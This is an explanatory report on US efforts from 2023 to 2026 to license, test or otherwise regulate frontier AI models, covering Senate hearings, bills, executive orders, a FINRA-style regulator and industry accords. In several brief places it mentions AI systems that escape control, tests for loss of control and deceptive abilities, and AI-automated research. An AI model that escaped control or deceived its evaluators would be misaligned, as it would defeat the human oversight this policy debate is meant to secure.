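Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. He argued that the United States could lead in setting international standards because few companies could build the most powerful models, which required scarce chips. However, the IAEA does not license power plants, and its inspectors need governments' permission to enter. North Korea expelled them in 2002. Inspectors might be able to count AI chips much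 as they account for uranium, but trained models would probably be harder to track because they are files that people can easily copy.

Marcus proposed something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but for AI safety. CERN does research and has no power over companies, so it is a precedent for the publicly funded science Marcus wanted but has little relevance to licensing.

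### An agency or lawsuits

Support for an agency crossed party lines. Graham wanted one that could issue licenses and take them away. Welch had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology, and he and Senator Michael Bennet planned to reintroduce a bill to create a commission on digital platforms. Durbin said he hoped Congress would create an agency.

Booker cited car regulation as a precedent, naming the Environmental Protection Agency, NHTSA and the agency that oversees trucking companies. The example supports specialized regulation, but it fits poorly with a single AI regulator because several federal agencies regulate cars. It also gives mixed support for requiring approval before sale, since carmakers need a government certificate for emissions but not for safety.

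Hawley, the main skeptic, said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed instead that Congress give anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue AI companies, including in class actions. Marcus replied that lawsuits could take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. It was unclear, for instance, who could sue over billions of pieces of false information when no single piece did much damage. Hawley answered that the threat of a huge lawsuit would change companies' behavior before any case reached a verdict.

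A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator is watching. But that incentive weakens when harm is hard to trace, as Tutt had warned, or when the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

Blumenthal was noncommittal about an agency in May. By the next hearing, on July 25, he had decided that the country needed one, and he wanted it both to make rules and to fund research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. The transcript of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), includes further comparisons with transport. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared future models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He asked for mandatory safety tests before release, some by outsiders. Stuart Russell, a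 computer scientist at Berkeley, said that AI should be as predictable as an airplane's autopilot, and supported licensing, a national agency and the recall of systems that break the rules. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the machine-learning methods behind modern AI, also asked for licenses.

Amodei admitted that his own proposal had a serious difficulty, because testers could not easily find all of a model's bad behavior without first releasing the model to many users, and the release creates the risk. He therefore asked Congress to fund research on testing as well as the tests themselves.

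### The framework of September 2023

In September, Senator Blumenthal's office published the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a short outline by Blumenthal and Hawley of a proposed law. It included both the agency Blumenthal now favored and the lawsuits Hawley had proposed.

The framework would require companies to register with an "independent oversight body" if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's then-leading GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The first category follows Altman's proposal to regulate powerful models regardless of their use, and the second is closer to Montgomery's proposal for rules on specific uses.

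To get a license, a company would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. It would also publish a database of models and incidents, and report on AI's economic effects, including those on jobs. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, meant to limit regulatory capture and movement between the body and the industry. The senators also suggested considering enforcement powers for state attorneys general.

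The framework would let people sue when an AI system invades their privacy, violates their civil rights or causes other harm that courts recognize. It would also make clear that AI companies could not use Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, as a defense. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a separate bill on that point.

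The framework's licensing system is weaker than FDA approval. The company holds the license, and the conditions concern the programs it runs. A developer would have to test each model, but the framework does not require the oversight body to review the results or the model to pass. The license is closer to an FAA production certificate, which covers a manufacturer's quality system, than to the approval of a drug. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, however, an AI company would not also need government approval of its designs.

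The senators left most of the difficult choices for later. They set no capability threshold and did not say whether a company needed a license to train a model or only to release it. They did not mention a budget, name an existing agency as a model or explain what would happen to a company that stopped meeting the conditions. They also did not define "independent", and after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling the president could almost certainly dismiss the heads of such a body at will. The senators' 2025 bill settled some of these questions.

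The subcommittee held its third hearing on September 12. *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Blumenthal's office, listed Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia among the witnesses. Microsoft had made its own proposal for a licensing agency in May. It also wanted "safety brakes" for AI that controls systems such as power grids, and compared them to the emergency brakes on elevators and trains. The framework uses the phrase more loosely. Its examples are telling people when AI is making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review, neither of which would stop a malfunctioning system.

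### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Hawley's worry about regulatory capture was also the main objection outside Congress. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the magazine Reason and the free-market think tank R Street Institute warned that licensing would protect large AI companies from competition. Marcus had also warned at the hearing that heavy requirements might keep out small companies while doing little for safety.

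American history gives this objection some force. Welch had cited the commission that Congress created in the 1880s to control the railroads, but that agency later shielded railroads and trucking companies from competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, received 79 applications to start new airlines between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. But these agencies decided whether the market needed another company, whereas a safety regulator decides whether an applicant can operate safely. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, many new ones entered the market even though they still had to satisfy the FAA. For AI, the greater danger is probably that small companies couldn't afford to produce the safety evidence a regulator would require.

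Critics also saw self-interest in Altman's request for licensing, though his motive does not determine whether licensing would work. Both Altman and IBM had an interest in the outcome, but IBM opposed a new agency. By 2025 Altman had turned against government approval before release, which is hard to explain if he had been counting on licensing to keep competitors out.

The framework's best protection against capture is probably the right to sue. If the oversight body became too friendly with the industry, victims could still go to court, and so could state attorneys general if Congress gave them the power. Conflict-of-interest rules are less reliable because the government has to enforce them.

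### Start-ups and open models

Altman told Welch that regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that smaller companies and independent researchers needed room to work. A threshold could exempt most of these smaller developers. But Altman conceded that a smaller model could still cause great harm.

The framework is harder to apply to open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and alter the model. A developer could test such a model before publishing it but could not monitor every copy or report every incident afterward. The framework's category of models "used in high-risk situations," read literally, might also require a developer to register because a stranger had used its model for facial recognition.

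Bengio thought governments should stop companies from publishing more large models. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that training one could cost $100 million, but someone else could adapt it very cheaply, for example to imitate internet trolls. If Bengio was right, one purpose of licensing would be to restrict the largest open models. Opponents would answer that start-ups and academic researchers depend on those models because they cannot afford to train their own.

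### Where to set the threshold

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman which systems would need a license. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he would prefer to use capabilities, such as the ability to influence a person's behavior or beliefs or the ability to help create new biological agents.

The first example is broad enough that it probably covered chatbots already on the market. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had cited an experiment in which people's views changed after they used an opinionated language model. But Altman told Hirono that he wanted licensing for more powerful future systems, and that the models of 2023 did not need it. Blumenthal and Hawley evidently disagreed, since they named GPT-4 in their framework.

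Computing power is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it goes out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power, and a fixed threshold would miss the newer model. Altman accepted that the threshold might have to fall, but a lower one would cover more of the small companies he wanted to spare.

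Supporters could reply that Congress should let the agency set the number, because the agency can change it faster than Congress can pass a law. Altman had asked for standards that a broad group of experts would regularly update. Regular updates would solve the problem of speed, but they would also give companies a reason to lobby the agency about every revision.

### Money and expertise

The most practical objection came from Blumenthal himself, who warned in May that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. He said that for every success in government regulation, one could think of five failures, a judgment he applied to the FDA and the IAEA.

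Fees could partly fund an AI agency. Congress has let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews since 1992, and the agency used the fees to hire reviewers and speed up decisions. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs. An AI agency would have far fewer companies to charge, and it might hesitate to refuse a license to one that supplied a large part of its budget.

Expertise would be harder to get. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend others. Many of the people who can judge frontier models work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies, so the framework's conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder to hire them.

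## What became of the licensing proposal, 2024 to 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced their 2023 framework as a bill. In December 2024, five other senators, led by the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that would review frontier models before release. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later. In September 2025, Hawley revived the two halves of the framework as separate bills, neither of which would create a license. One, introduced with Durbin, would let people sue AI companies over defective products. The other, introduced with Blumenthal, would require government tests of the most powerful models.

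### Altman's reversal

In 2023 Sam Altman asked for an agency that could grant and revoke AI licenses, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. He wanted a single, light set of federal rules.

In 2023 Altman had wanted to license only future, more powerful systems, but he had also wanted models to pass specific tests before release. Such a test is a form of approval if the government enforces it. The politics had changed too. President Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, and the committee had called the hearing to discuss how the United States could win an AI race with China.

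### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Department of Energy would run a testing program, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and trained parameters on request. The senators may have chosen the department because its national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, published by an advocacy group that supports the bill, the tests would look for ways to turn a model into a weapon and for signs that its developers could lose control of it.

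The bill would prohibit developers from releasing a model until they had complied, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The largest companies could afford $365 million a year, but because the release itself would be illegal, a court could presumably order a company to stop.

Unlike a licensing law, the bill sets no standard for the model to meet. A developer that submitted a model and answered the department's questions could apparently release it even if it did badly in the tests. So if the tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the government would need some other legal power to keep the model off the market. The department would report to Congress every year and recommend rules, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This design is close to Carpenter's advice to learn from lighter forms of regulation before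 requiring approval.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

### Federal control without a regulator

In June 2026, after officials became alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to carry out cyberattacks, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. National security agencies devise a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed a classified threshold. The government then asks the developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

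The federation objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI companies for money. The FAA also writes and applies its own rules, but they are public, so a manufacturer can read them before designing an aircraft and dispute what they mean, which an AI developer cannot do with a secret threshold.

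The order relies on voluntary cooperation, but that month the administration also used export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic temporarily disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

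On July 3, a few weeks after the government delayed one company's model and forced another to withdraw two, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying that a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress. But the AI companies had already faced some of the delay of FDA-style approval without its published procedures.

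In late July the administration was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether companies could really decline.

### A regulator modeled on FINRA

The administration was meanwhile considering a more permanent arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal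 on July 14.

FINRA gets its power from compulsory membership. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and FINRA checks a firm's finances, managers and compliance plans before admitting it. Brokers also have to pass exams. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA drafts the rules and submits them to the SEC, which usually invites public comment and can reject them.

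FINRA's examiners inspect member firms, and its hearing panels can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it from the industry. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can change its rules and remove its officers.

FINRA approves firms and brokers but not the stocks they sell, so the AI proposal most like it is the company license in the 2023 framework. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes Hassabis's proposal for a body that would receive each frontier model up to 30 days before release and test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but later they could not release a model in the United States without a review. Reviewing individual models is much closer to what the FDA and FAA do, though this review would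 be far quicker than the FDA's, which aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug ten months after accepting it.

Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's plan. If Altman's praise extended to the compulsory stage, he had mostly returned to his 2023 position.

A FINRA-style body would have one clear advantage over a federal agency: it could pay salaries well above the civil-service scale, which might solve part of the hiring problem that worried Blumenthal. But it could not compel anyone to join without a new law, because the SEC's existing authority covers securities, not the safety of software. A developer abroad could also stay outside it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released a model that month that rivaled more expensive American ones. The FDA, by comparison, can have foreign drugs stopped at the border and unapproved ones seized.

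The courts may further limit a private AI regulator. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably does not let a private organization put a company out of business on its own authority. A private AI regulator might likewise have to let a government agency review its refusal of a model before the refusal took effect. The FDA and FAA do not face this limit because they are part of the government.

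FINRA's record is mixed. A committee of its board found in 2009 that its examiners had missed several chances to uncover Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud. But the SEC, which had suspected Stanford since 1997, was also slow to act, so the failure does not show that a government agency would have done better.

### The choices in designing it

The Council on Foreign Relations considers a body modeled on FINRA reasonable but warns that public trust in it could depend on the details. Its first concern is independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and many bad mortgage securities got top ratings. FINRA tries to protect its independence by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry has, but those representatives can also develop conflicts of interest.

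The comparison with rating agencies is weaker than it looks. A rating agency that was too strict risked losing a bank's business to a competitor, but AI developers would have no other regulator to turn to if the law created only one and made them all pay for it. Drug companies already pay for much of the FDA's work on this basis. Industry money could still influence the regulator through its budget or board, but the pressure would be less direct.

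The council proposes splitting the work into three functions. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Evaluation would have its own structure and finances.

The body would face a secrecy problem that FINRA has never had, because a test that shows how a model can break into a power grid is itself valuable to an enemy. Its early access to every leading model would also make it an obvious target for spies. If intelligence agencies controlled it tightly, the public and foreign governments would have less reason to trust its conclusions. The council also doubts that people would trust a body that tested only for the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs and privacy.

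The regulator would also need guaranteed access to models. Outside testers need each company's permission, which usually comes with a confidentiality agreement and covers one release at a time. Even with access, testers would lack settled methods. Models improve until they answer nearly every question in a test correctly, test results often come without a margin of error, and a certificate may no longer describe a system after its developer changes it.

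OpenAI's regulatory proposal of June 2026 had a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company had worked out how federal law should override state law in much more detail than how to measure risk, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessments. The FAA can delegate checks to Boeing's staff because a detailed rulebook specifies what to check, and an AI regulator would have to write such a rulebook before it could do the same.

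### The White House accord

On September 29 the administration signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

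The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

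The accord is weaker than FINRA in the respects that matter most for safety. Companies write their own standards and choose their own auditors, which recreates the incentive that corrupted credit ratings. Public companies also choose the accountants who audit their finances, but in 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect and discipline those accountants. No such board supervises AI auditors. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers about their practices, so a company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises might face some legal risk.

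Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers testers like Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for more than a century. Manufacturers pay for its tests, but in its early years it was also supported by fire insurers, who lost money when dangerous products passed. AI auditors might have similar backers if insurers began to cover large AI losses, though Lorica doubts that anyone can price the risk yet.

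### Amodei's legislative plan

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the government to go further. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had named the FAA as a model for regulating AI. Qualified third parties would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. The testers could work for an agency like the FAA or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected.

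On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a broader law while again rejecting a general pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five principles:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with power to block training as well as release.
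- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait, probably 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Companies could not train or release models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept pace.

Unlike Altman's 2023 proposal, the plan would license the tester instead of the developer. It also covers work inside the company before a model goes on sale.

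Amodei's precedent for the embedded evaluators is bank supervision. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks all year and see confidential records. Bank supervision suits AI better than aircraft certification does in one respect, because a bank's risks change from week to week, as a model's do during training. But access did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The Federal Reserve found in its own review that its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings open at the bank and had not forced it to fix the problems quickly enough.

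*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had made a related criticism of Amodei's first essay on the subject, from September. It argued that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators whom a company invites in voluntarily have no such backing. The November plan partly answers this by asking for a law. Altman and Musk had responded favorably to the September essay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), but that did not commit them to the details that followed.

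Anthropic also adopted a shorter waiting period of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short and imagines that six more generations of models might lead to superintelligence. Over six generations, a 14-day wait would add at most 12 weeks, while the proposed legal wait would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter if companies used the time for other necessary work.

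Enforcement would require defining the forbidden work. Lorica asks whether the definition would cover using an AI agent to improve the software that trains a model, or only letting the agent run experiments and pick the best results. A narrow definition would be easy to get around, but a broad one would stop ordinary engineering, because AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies.

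### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Sacks had opposed government approval throughout the year, and in September he argued that product liability should discipline AI companies instead (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Hawley had made much the same argument in 2023, before he sponsored a bill to require tests.

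Sacks objects more specifically to the threshold for frontier models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he wrote in October that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. The leading models are now trained with about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that this version would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

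That is a good argument for a higher threshold. Even Hawley and Blumenthal's bill starts ten times higher, at 10²⁶. It is a weaker argument against the November plan, which Parekh describes as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. Its waiting period would mostly slow whoever was ahead and give competitors time to catch up. The cost of assessments and audits could still favor large companies.

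Any new law will probably have to wait for the next Congress. Parekh noted in a second post on the plan that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. They would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Lorica, writing before the election, thought such proposals might struggle to become law but could become tests for candidates in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.
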